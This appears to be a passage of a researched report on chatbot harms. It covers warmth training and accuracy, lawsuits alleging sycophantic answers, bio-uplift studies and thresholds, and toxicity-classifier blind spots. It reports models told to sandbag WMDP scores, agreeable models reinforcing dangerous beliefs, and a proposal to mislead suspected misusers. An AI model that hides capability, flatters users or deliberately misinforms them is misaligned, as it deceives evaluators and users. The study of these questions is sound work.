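Neutral training caused most of the accuracy loss in Llama and Qwen, and warmth added a little. In DeepSeek, the warm version did better than the neutral one. Shi and colleagues blame distribution shift, a mismatch between the material a model trains on and the tasks it is later given. The training data consisted of long, rambling conversations, while the tests consisted of single factual questions. When they trained on 4,803 examples closer to the tests' subjects, accuracy on trivia and TruthfulQA stayed within 3 points of the original, even when all the replies were warm.

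These results make it hard to attribute all of the damage to warmth, at least in small models. But the paper's claim that warmth "is not the root cause" is too strong, and some of the evidence against it comes from the paper itself. On a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the warm models trained on the better-matched examples lost 23, 9 and 13 points. Models that used a warm tone only for emotional subjects did better in all three cases. This part of the study had no neutral version, so it can't separate the effect of warmth from the effect of training, but it does suggest that using a warm tone for every subject does some harm.

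Shi and colleagues also tried the Oxford team's warm instructions as a prompt, without any fine-tuning. Llama's accuracy fell from 74.3% to 57.9% on TruthfulQA and from 55.0% to 42.6% on the medical exam questions, so fine-tuning can't explain these declines. The comparison prompt told the model to focus on accuracy, which may account for some of the difference. The results also varied by task and model. Llama's trivia score rose slightly, while GPT-4o-mini lost 11 points on trivia and only about 1 on TruthfulQA.

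Ibrahim and colleagues' best evidence is still their cold models, which show that training on these conversations need not reduce accuracy in larger models. Shi and colleagues' main argument doesn't address this evidence. However, Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the cold and warm replies may differ in more than warmth. A concise, direct style might itself improve accuracy and hide some damage from the training data. The two experiments also used different model sizes, amounts of data and question formats, so both teams could be right about the models they tested. Training original, neutral, warm and cold versions of the same large models would settle much of the dispute.

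*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training also makes models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The Oxford team had found no such weakness with its own test. Cheung and Yang propose training on conversations in which the user is disagreeable and the model stays warm while calming things down. With suitable examples, a model might learn to be warm without agreeing, as a kind doctor can be when telling a frightened patient that a rumor is false.

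Evidence from released products also suggests that warmth and safety can change separately. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in early 2026, thousands of users complained that newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models on 14 scripted emotional conversations. Their average empathy scores were almost identical, between 8.73 and 8.83 out of 10. The score for recognizing a crisis rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, while the score for avoiding harmful advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. An LLM judge assigned these scores, and LLM judges can be unreliable in specialized areas such as financial advice, so small differences deserve caution. Still, how caring these models sounded would have been a poor guide to which gave safer advice.

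### The states' case against agreeable answers

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the states allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in ways that encourage trust, and that this can lead it to reinforce dangerous beliefs and give harmful medical advice. RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026) quotes a press release in which the Arizona attorney general blames "a trained tendency toward agreement" for overwhelming ChatGPT's safeguards. The complaints also concern self-harm and violence, where the alleged danger comes more from encouragement or practical help than from false statements.

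OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading, age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. According to *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice* (McLaughlin, 2026), a company spokesman said that no system can be perfect and that OpenAI will keep working with experts on further safeguards. No court has found the states' allegations to be true.

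The warmth experiments give the states' theory some support, since GPT-4o was one of the models that became less accurate. But the researchers had retrained it themselves, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI's training had the same effect, let alone that an agreeable answer injured a particular person. Ibrahim and colleagues do mention that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality because of concerns about sycophancy, which suggests that the problem can occur in a released product.

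The consumer protection claims may not depend on resolving the scientific dispute over what share of the errors comes from a warm tone. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of promoting ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks. To decide that claim, a court would have to compare what OpenAI told the public with what it knew.

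## Accurate instructions that help people do serious harm

Hazardous instructions are accurate, usable guidance that helps a person cause serious harm. While correcting a false health claim makes it safe, correcting an error in the instructions for a weapon makes them more dangerous because they then work.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, named the general problem in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, when the information may cause harm or "enable some agent to cause harm". He leaves out false information because many of the ways it hurts people are obvious. He also leaves out commands, such as a dictator's order to invade, because the harm comes from the speech act of giving the order.

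Bostrom calls dangerous details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, data hazards. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, because a well-prepared person can work them out. An attention hazard arises when somebody points out a particularly potent possibility that was already public. A chatbot could create any of these by supplying a figure, suggesting an approach or picking the most promising option from a long list.

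### Truth, error and victims

The three kinds of politely worded harm differ in whether they are true and in whom they hurt:

| | Is it true? | Whom it mainly hurts | What happens if someone corrects the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped inference | Often hard to say, and it may start from an accurate statistic | The person or group it describes | The conclusion loses its support |
| Misinformation | No, or it misleads | The reader who believes it, and anyone in that reader's care | The answer becomes safe |
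| Hazardous instructions | Yes | Other people, who never see the answer | The answer becomes more dangerous |

A fact-checker can't filter out hazardous instructions that are accurate. A correct account of how a poison acts on the body would pass the medical screen that Alber and colleagues built. If a developer also used such a tool to correct answers, it would correct errors in dangerous instructions too.

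Someone who gets bad advice about antibiotics would want a warning, but someone who asks for help with a weapon wants accurate instructions and doesn't need to be told they are dangerous. User ratings don't protect against this harm either, because this user would rate an accurate answer highly.

### What uplift depends on

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model's help than with the other resources available to them. One way to put a number on it is:

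Uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success with other resources

Some studies divide the two chances instead of subtracting. Either way, an answer can be alarming to read and still provide almost no uplift.

A harmless example, making a soufflé, shows what makes instructions useful to a beginner. Specificity matters, because a description of how the egg whites look when it is time to stop beating is more useful than "Beat the egg whites well." The details also have to be correct, because a wrong oven temperature ruins the dish, and a beginner won't spot the mistake as an experienced cook would. If the beginner already owns a good cookbook, a chatbot that repeats the same recipe adds nothing.

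Completeness matters most in long projects, where every step has to work. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is the product of the chances for each one:

P(finish) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

If a project has five steps that each succeed half the time, the whole project succeeds 3.1% of the time. An answer that raises every step's chance to 60% raises the overall chance to 7.8%, while an answer that makes only one step certain raises it to 6.3%. If the user still can't do one of the steps, the overall chance is zero, however good the advice on the others is.

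AI companies ask specialists to judge these qualities directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company offers only to vetted users, describes a scale from 0 to 4 for uplift. A score of 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches, 2 means specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and 4 means rare insights that only a world-leading expert could give. A second scale, from 0 to 3, rates whether the resulting plan would hold together from beginning to end. The reviewers also noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, which included quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, while other users carried the errors forward.

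### The same question from two people

Information is dual-use if people can use it for both beneficial and harmful purposes. A chemistry teacher preparing a lesson on home safety might ask a chatbot which cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed. A good answer warns against mixing them, explains the reaction in a sentence and tells people to get into fresh air if it happens. Another user might send exactly the same question because he wants to hurt a housemate. A filter that reads only the text can't treat the two requests differently. It could respond to the second user's purpose if he mentioned it, but a careful person would leave it out.

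In this case the chatbot can answer both users with the warning and leave out amounts and conditions, because the warning is most of what the teacher needs and gives the other user little. In research biology, however, the useful and dangerous parts are often the same. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that the Stanford researcher Brian Hie used an AI system to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria, and that newer versions can generate proteins that might help fight cancer but might also produce new toxins.

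Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated actors exploit this ambiguity by making dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The company first responded by launching its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked. That protects against disguised requests, but it also keeps students and doctors from getting answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a later arrangement, in which a single model has two names. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. This lets the company judge purpose from the applicant, whom it can at least check, rather than from the text of a request.

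Sometimes a person's purpose also becomes clear only from a series of requests. A burglar could ask when the local schools close for the summer, how a certain brand of alarm works and how long the police usually take to arrive. Parents, homeowners and journalists ask the same things, and each answer is harmless on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of this kind for self-harm and violence, in which the whole conversation can reveal a danger that typically no single message does. OpenAI has added a safeguard that combines warning signs across conversations.

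A determined user can spread questions across several companies' chatbots. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, call such a combination a mosaic. Each company would see only some of the questions, so even a filter that checks the full conversation history on its own service could miss the pattern.

### Questions next door to the dangerous ones

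Hazardous knowledge is difficult to measure because a public test of how to build weapons would itself be an information hazard. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, instead uses questions about the precursors, neighbors and components of dangerous information. Experts wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity for the first version, at a cost of more than $200,000, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material. The benchmark was mainly intended for research on unlearning, a technique for making a model forget dangerous material. Researchers can check whether the model's score on these questions falls while its scores on ordinary tests hold up.

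The benchmark is now little help in identifying dangerous models, because many models do well on it. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four openly available models scored between 78.1% and 86.4% on the biology questions and between 64.6% and 76.5% on the chemistry questions. Guessing would give 25% in chemistry, where each question has four options. Only one of the four models refused any questions, and it refused fewer than 2% of them.

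A high score is also weak evidence of uplift. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that choosing among four options doesn't test whether a model would give dangerous help in a conversation, or whether it could apply its knowledge to a task with many steps. A low score can understate what a model knows. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do badly on purpose, their accuracy on WMDP fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The models had lost no knowledge, so a developer who sees a low score still has to find out whether the model doesn't know the answers or is withholding them.

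### Tests that experts mostly fail

In 2025, researchers from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and other institutions introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks for the most likely cause. According to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, the team wanted questions that nobody could answer with a web search, including ones that depend on images or on advice that experienced scientists pass on in person. Such advice is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a job and rarely write down.

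The test has 322 questions, each followed by four to ten statements. A test-taker gets credit for a question only by selecting every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024. This strict scoring partly explains why 36 expert virologists averaged only 22.1%, even though they answered questions in their own areas and could look things up. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025. By September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached 58%.

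OpenAI uses this test and three others to judge whether a model could help a novice make a known biological threat. It compares each score with a mark based on experts' performance. GPT-6 Astra sometimes refused to answer, so OpenAI also calculates an upper limit that counts every refusal as a correct answer:

| Test | Questions | Expert mark | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
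| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes the mark on the tacit knowledge test only if refusals count as correct answers, and it may not have known the answer to every question it refused. It scored below the expert mark on the test of published laboratory procedures, but above it on the test of procedures that scientists had written down from their own work and never put online. The opposite result would be more likely if the model were only repeating public documents. The comparison is loose, though, because different scientists set the two marks, 19 for the published procedures and 12 for the unpublished ones.

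### Novices with and without chatbots

A model can contain a lot of knowledge without helping a beginner much, so researchers have begun to test people. Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 biology novices. Of these, 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program, and the other ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy. All 57 worked at a computer on sets of difficult biology problems. There were eight sets, and the longest took up to 13 hours. Some novices could use only the internet, while others could also use models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

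With the models, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's summary describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the percentages is nearer 3.5. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models averaged 27.7%, above the experts' average, while novices without them averaged 5.1%. The design has some weaknesses, because the researchers randomly assigned the 47 technical participants to the two conditions but alternated the other ten in a fixed order, and some participants already had experience writing prompts.

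Models showed no benefit on one set of problems, a long virology task. The internet-only group scored 58.2% and the group with models 53.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone had received the scientific paper the task was based on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage, because the models would otherwise have helped people find and understand the paper. This explanation isn't certain, because the researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake and some models refused to help.

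*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial by the nonprofit Active Site that tested hands-on work. Over eight weeks in a real laboratory, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Neither group received any technical instruction.

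On the study's main measure, four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This null result doesn't establish that the models were useless. The team had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, but the tasks turned out to be far harder. With so few successes, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead, at 7.8%.

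More detailed measurements suggest that the models helped slightly. In growing cells, the core task that the most people completed, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further through most of the procedures. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The low end of that range would mean that the models made success less likely, and they are unlikely to have made it more than about 2.6 times as likely.

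Errors in the models' advice seem to be one reason for the small effect. Joe Torres, who co-led the trial, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In a separate analysis of the participants' conversations, SecureBio and RAND also found frequent wrong advice and concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because a video can show careful handling. Heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells.

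If mistakes hold novices back, a developer might supply them on purpose. Zhang and colleagues suggest that misleading answers can deter misuse better than refusals, because a determined user can easily recognize a refusal and look elsewhere. But the chatbot can't reliably tell a user who intends harm from a medical student, so it would misinform the student too.

The two studies are compatible, since one measured answers at a computer and the other work with cells and pipettes. Both used models from 2025, and newer models do considerably better on the Virology Capabilities Test. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

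### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic each define two levels of danger in biology and chemistry, and require stronger safeguards at each. The lower level concerns known weapons and relatively unskilled people. OpenAI's "High" level covers models that could meaningfully help a novice, and Anthropic's CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree. The upper level concerns new weapons. OpenAI's "Critical" level covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or could complete the whole process without human intervention. Anthropic's CB-2 covers models that could replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit.

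In September 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as High, and Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities. Both companies concluded that their models had not reached the upper level. The lower classifications are precautions, and OpenAI notes that further laboratory trials might change its conclusion. OpenAI took the same precaution in 2025, when its *ChatGPT agent* report classified that product as High without definitive evidence that it could help a novice in this way.

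Anthropic's specialists disagreed about how useful Mythos 5.1 was. Two of the chemists rated it about as helpful as a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. The biologists' median score was 2, and nobody gave a 4. The company based its decision about CB-2 partly on the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment, and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

A defensive exercise gives some idea of how much the model can help less specialized scientists. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every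 measure. With only five teams, the exercise at most suggests that a model can make up for missing expertise in people who already have a doctorate. The novice trials did not include such people.

Companies that evaluate their own models have a conflict of interest. In its *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, MCNAIR urges Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with outside groups, run larger studies with people and commission independent risk assessments.

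Models' capabilities have advanced further in cybersecurity. OpenAI rates Astra as Critical in this area, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The user's skill matters much less when a model can carry out an attack itself, and cyberattacks don't require lab work such as keeping cells alive.

### "It's already on the internet"

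A common objection is that chatbots learn from public documents, so they can't tell a dangerous person anything that a search engine wouldn't. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made this argument after several biosecurity experts told *The New York Times* in April 2026 that chatbots had given them detailed advice on turning pathogens into weapons. The companies replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, SFist reports.

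Some evidence supports the objection. In the Active Site trial, the internet-only group completed the core tasks about as often as the group with models. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the benefit disappeared on the one task where everybody had the key paper. An answer that repeats a document the user already has and understands provides no uplift.

Most people don't start with the right document, though. Bostrom observes that someone who wants to do harm has countless ways to try, and that pointing out the most potent ones shortens the search even if all of them are public. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, similarly contrasts typing one question and getting everything synthesized with "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". A chatbot may also provide information that a user would never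 have searched for. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford who tested one, said it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it".

The other reply is that chatbots can help with troubleshooting. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, points out in the Hindustan Times article that unleashing a deadly agent takes more than putting DNA or RNA into cells and hoping for a virus. According to the article, working out why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next one is an essential skill that nobody can learn from a textbook alone. Instructions can therefore be public for years without most people being able to follow them. A chatbot that diagnoses the failure gives help that the instructions don't, and current models troubleshoot better than most experts on the Virology Capabilities Test.

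But if handling cells takes tacit knowledge that a textbook can't teach, a page of text from a chatbot may not teach it either, which would limit the danger. This is probably why some trial participants preferred YouTube. How much a chatbot adds to public information depends on the user and the task, and may change with each new model. The companies allow for this better in their classifications than they did in their reply to the newspaper. They classify their latest models as possibly able to help a novice, even though those models learned mostly from public material.

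## Why toxicity classifiers pass politely worded harm

A toxicity classifier can catch most insults and still pass most of the harm that a chatbot words politely. An argument with five premises explains why:

1. Human raters label the training comments for rudeness.
2. In those comments, harm and rude words tend to occur together.
3. A classifier learns the features that predict the labels most easily, and rude words are among the easiest.
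4. The classifier receives a text without the question it answers or the facts it concerns.
5. Whether a text is harmful often depends on that question or those facts.

If all five hold, politely worded harm should get low toxicity scores. But the evidence for the five is uneven, and stereotypes, false claims and hazardous instructions don't all depend on the same ones.

### What the labels record

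Perspective's raters judged how offensive comments were, not whether they were accurate. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), which compares the documentation of five commercial moderation services, quotes Perspective's description of its score as the "likelihood that a reader interprets the comment" as having a given attribute. Someone who reads sympathetic advice to take antibiotics for a cold will probably not find it rude. If so, a low score is a correct prediction, and a more accurate classifier would also give the advice a low score.

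This premise alone is almost enough to explain why classifiers pass false claims and hazardous instructions. The other premises matter more for polite stereotypes, which some raters would mark as toxic if they noticed them.

Some classifiers do have labels for content. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) lists 11 categories that OpenAI's moderation service used at the time, including instructions for self-harm. But none of them covers falsehoods, weapons or drugs.

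Researchers who ask raters about harm in general may leave out falsehoods too. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had 17 pairs of students rate chatbot answers for five kinds of harm. They excluded misinformation because judging it takes outside knowledge. *BeaverTails* (2023), a collection of questions and chatbot answers labeled for 14 kinds of harm, counts misinformation as harmful only when it bears on ethics, law or safety. Under its guidelines, an answer that falsely describes January 6, 2021 as the date of a Ukrainian presidential election is acceptable.

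### Rude words as a shortcut

Suppose that 90% of the toxic comments in a training set contain a rude word. A model can catch those by learning only the rude words. To catch the other 10%, it would have to learn what people imply through sarcasm, euphemism or backhanded praise, which is much harder. It will probably learn the rude words first and may never learn much about implied meaning.

It is uncertain how closely harm and rude words go together in Perspective's training comments. In *BeaverTails*, the label for discrimination and stereotypes correlates moderately (0.408) with the label for hate speech and offensive language, but those labels describe chatbot answers, and the pattern may differ in comment sections. Inan and colleagues write that the harm in people's posts is typically limited to hate speech, while a filter for chatbots has to deal with a broader range. If so, the shortcut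 would work well on the comments that Perspective learned from and badly on chatbot answers. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) applies the term "portability trap" to this kind of mistake, moving an algorithm from one social setting to another without seeing how it may mislead people there.

*BeaverTails* provides better evidence that Perspective relies on particular words. It ran Perspective on four chatbots' answers to 140 malicious questions, joining each question to its answer. Human annotators, GPT-4 and the paper's own classifier judged nearly all of GPT-3.5's answers harmless. Perspective still flagged some of GPT-3.5's question-answer pairs on sexual subjects, probably because of explicit words in the questions. Adding text without such words tended to lower the score, so a long answer can dilute the effect of an alarming word.

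### The missing question and the missing facts

"Yes, that's perfectly safe" is a good answer to someone who asks about leaving a porch light on overnight, but a terrible one to someone who asks about leaving a baby in a parked car on a hot day. A classifier that receives only the answer must give it the same score in both cases.

An operator can supply the missing question by sending it along with the answer. *BeaverTails* did this, and Perspective still gave consistently low scores to harmful answers about terrorism, drugs and weapons. The missing question is therefore not the main reason Perspective passes such answers. Most hazardous instructions, such as a recipe for a bomb, are recognizable without the question anyway.

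Supplying the facts is harder. A wrong voting deadline looks just like a right one, and even people who write labeling rules can make mistakes. The *BeaverTails* guidelines mark it as unsafe to tell someone that eating 4,000 milligrams of salt is fine if they control their other sources of salt. But the World Health Organization advises adults to eat less than 5,000 milligrams of salt a day, so 4,000 is within the limit. The guidelines may have confused salt with sodium, for which the limit is 2,000 milligrams.

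Whether a text is harmful can also depend on local customs and laws. In *RTP-LX*, de Wynter, Watts and colleagues give the example of asking what role a monarch has in a country. The question seems innocuous, but some answers could offend readers in Thailand, where criticizing the royal family can have legal consequences. A classifier could not infer the reader's location from the wording.

### How a good average hides the misses

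A classifier can have excellent recall overall even if it misses nearly all polite harm, provided that most of the harm in the test is rude. If r is the share of harmful texts that are rude, then:

Overall recall = r × (recall on rude harm) + (1 − r) × (recall on polite harm)

For illustration, suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.95 on rude harm and 0.10 on polite harm. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the result depends on the mix:

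| Share of harmful texts that are rude | Overall recall | Misses per 1,000 harmful texts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.865 | 135 |
| 50% | 0.525 | 475 |
| 5% | about 0.14 | about 858 |

The classifier is the same in every row. A company might measure its recall as 0.865 on a comment section and then use it on a chatbot that rarely swears, where it would miss about six of every seven harmful answers.

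For *Llama Guard*, Inan and colleagues had specialists label 13,997 answers that a Llama model gave to prompts people had written to provoke harm. Of the 7,447 harmful answers, 58% helped to plan crimes, 26% concerned violence or hate and 5% were sexual. Even if every answer in the last two groups were rude, the illustrative classifier would have an overall recall of only 0.36. Ordinary users ask for help with crimes much less often, so the mix in everyday use will be different.

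The mix of texts also affects comparisons between tools. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) found a correlation of 0.78 between Perspective and Llama Guard scores on English texts from a toxicity test, although Perspective was better at detecting openly offensive language and Llama Guard could identify subtler unsafe answers. *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2024) looked only at 210 responses with a Perspective score above 0.9 on at least one measure. Llama Guard flagged just 49 of them as unsafe under its default settings, and 68 when the researchers gave it Perspective's definitions.

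### Hostility without offensive words

In 2023, researchers measured how often classifiers missed toxic texts of several kinds. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, used offensive tweets, two collections of implicit hate, and toxic replies that GPT-3.5 had written without offensive words. One of the collections, ToxiGen, consists of statements about minority groups that GPT-3 generated. The other, Latent Hatred, comes from hate groups on Twitter. These are the miss rates for three of the five classifiers:

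| Toxic texts | Perspective | OpenAI's moderation service | Classifier trained on ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 14.1% | 73.2% | 14.4% |
| ToxiGen | 72.3% | 67.9% | 34.0% |
| Latent Hatred | 72.9% | 74.6% | 42.1% |
| GPT-3.5's replies | 96.7% | 96.7% | 75.1% |

The last row includes only replies that human annotators confirmed as toxic, about 57% of GPT-3.5's replies. One reply defends child labor in the Industrial Revolution by saying that children learned valuable skills, and Perspective scored it 0.03.

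Perspective's results fit the five-premise argument well. Perspective caught most of the tweets with offensive words, just over a quarter of the implicit hate and almost none of the GPT-3.5 replies. Catching some of the implicit hate suggests that it does more than match words. But the texts also differ in length, topic and origin, so wording may not explain the whole increase in misses.

OpenAI's service missed 73.2% of the offensive tweets, a larger share than it missed of ToxiGen, even though the tweets were collected by searching for openly offensive words. One likely reason is that the service had no category for swearing as such. Another may be its threshold for flagging text. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) compared the service with Perspective on a different set of tweets and found a correlation of 0.72 between OpenAI's highest score for each tweet and Perspective's toxicity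 score. The two services therefore rank tweets in a broadly similar way, and OpenAI's may flag fewer of them because of where the company set the threshold, even if the model picks up the offensive words.

These figures are out of date, because GPT-3.5 is an old model and companies have changed their classifiers since. They also cover a limited range of harm. When Wen and colleagues sorted GPT-3.5's toxic replies, about a third offended the user, a third were unfair or discriminatory, and most of the rest agreed with something toxic the user had said. The figures are good evidence about implied insults and prejudice, but they don't measure how classifiers score false medical claims or instructions for weapons.

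Language models that work from written definitions of harm also struggle with subtle prejudice, so labels for rudeness can't be the only cause. De Wynter and colleagues gave ten models definitions and examples of eight kinds of harm, then asked them to rate about 1,100 toxic prompts in each of 28 languages. The models could detect insults, violence and sexual content, but they agreed much less with people about bias, attacks on identity and microaggressions, which are subtle slights such as asking someone "where are you really from?"

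The prompts contained fairly few obvious warning signs. A list of offensive words caught only 24.3% of the prompts on average, ranging from 10% in Japanese to 46% in Thai. Human raters agreed with one another about as well on the subtle categories as on the others, so confusion among raters can't be the main cause of the models' errors. The models tended to treat a harm as either absent or extreme and to miss the cases in between.

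Simple accuracy hid this weakness, as it can when most texts should get the same label. Llama Guard matched the human labels more often than any of the other language models, but came second to last on a measure that corrects for agreement by chance. GPT-4 Turbo did best on the corrected measure, but its score was still 0.22 below the 0.62 that people reached with one another. All ten models date from May 2024 or earlier, and de Wynter and colleagues expect newer ones to do better.

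### Scores on hazardous instructions

*SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) directly tests how toxicity scores handle dangerous help. The team put 100 requests about self-harm, physical harm, illegal items, fraud and child abuse to 15 language models, with and without an instruction to be safe. Three trained annotators reviewed each answer. They labeled 608 of the 3,000 answers unsafe, and all three agreed in 92% of cases. The team then ran several filters on the requests and answers together. For Perspective, they flagged any pair whose highest score, out of six, was above 0.5.

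| | Unsafe answers flagged | Safe answers flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 18% | 14% | 72% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 29% | 19% | 70% |
| A filter that flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Perspective flagged unsafe answers only slightly more often than safe ones. Its accuracy was 72%, while a filter that never flagged anything would have scored 80%, because 80% of the answers were safe. Perspective flagged none of the unsafe answers about physical harm and 1% of those about illegal items.

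Missing categories are a large part of why Perspective passes politely worded harm. But OpenAI's service had a category for violence and still caught none of the unsafe answers about physical harm. Its training examples may not have prepared it for calm, helpful prose on the subject. With a threshold of 0.5 instead of OpenAI's own settings, the service caught 39% of unsafe answers instead of 29%, but it also flagged 23% of safe ones.

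The texts contained enough information for a better result, because GPT-4 caught 95% of the unsafe answers with a short instruction that defined no categories of harm. The missing facts in the fourth premise therefore matter little for this kind of content.

Inan and colleagues tested Perspective on individual kinds of harm without choosing a threshold. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes how precise a classifier is as someone lowers the threshold to catch more and more harmful texts. A perfect classifier gets 1. Random scores get roughly the share of harmful texts in the test, so a figure means little without that baseline. The baselines below are estimates from the number of answers in each category across the whole dataset:

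| Kind of harm in the answer | Random scores | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 0.23 | 0.558 |
| Sexual content | 0.05 | 0.161 |
| Self-harm | 0.01 | 0.093 |
| Criminal planning | 0.40 | 0.501 |
| Illegal weapons | 0.03 | 0.048 |
| Drugs and other controlled substances | 0.08 | 0.096 |

Perspective was far better than chance on violence and hate, where people often use hostile words, but barely better than chance on weapons and drugs. Its 0.501 for criminal planning is less impressive than its slightly higher score for hate, because criminal planning was so common in the data. The measure covers every threshold, so a stricter setting wouldn't improve these results. If anything, the test favored Perspective, because it compared each kind of harm only with safe answers, not with other harmful ones. Some of the groups were small, though, since the team tested on a random quarter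 of the data, which would contain only about 55 answers about weapons and 24 about self-harm.

### Scores on false claims

Two studies have compared toxicity with falsehood in social media posts. In *Angry but Accurate*, Choi and Ferrara (2026) started with 15,374 false claims about COVID-19 and used a language model to find 195,922 tweets from 2020 and 2021 that supported the claims and 68,815 that opposed them. They then compared the two groups on 23 features, including seven scores from Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier.

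The comparison used Cliff's delta, which comes from drawing one tweet at random from each group:

δ = P(supporting tweet scores higher) − P(opposing tweet scores higher)

A value of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher, and a value of 1 or −1 means that one group always does. All seven toxicity scores had values between −0.05 and 0.05. If ties are ignored, a false tweet would score as more toxic than a tweet from the other group at most about 52.5% of the time, so a toxicity score is almost useless for finding false tweets.

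Emotion differed slightly more. Tweets that opposed false claims were angrier (δ = −0.098) and sadder (δ = −0.125) than those that supported them. People who correct a falsehood are often exasperated by it. Choi and Ferrara warn that a moderation system that treats emotional posts as likely misinformation could suppress the corrections. A classifier trained on all 23 features, including some that described the users, could tell the groups apart only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

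The model that sorted the tweets was 82.8% accurate on a test set, and its mistakes may have hidden part of a real difference in toxicity. But if false tweets were much ruder than corrections, some of the difference should still have shown up.

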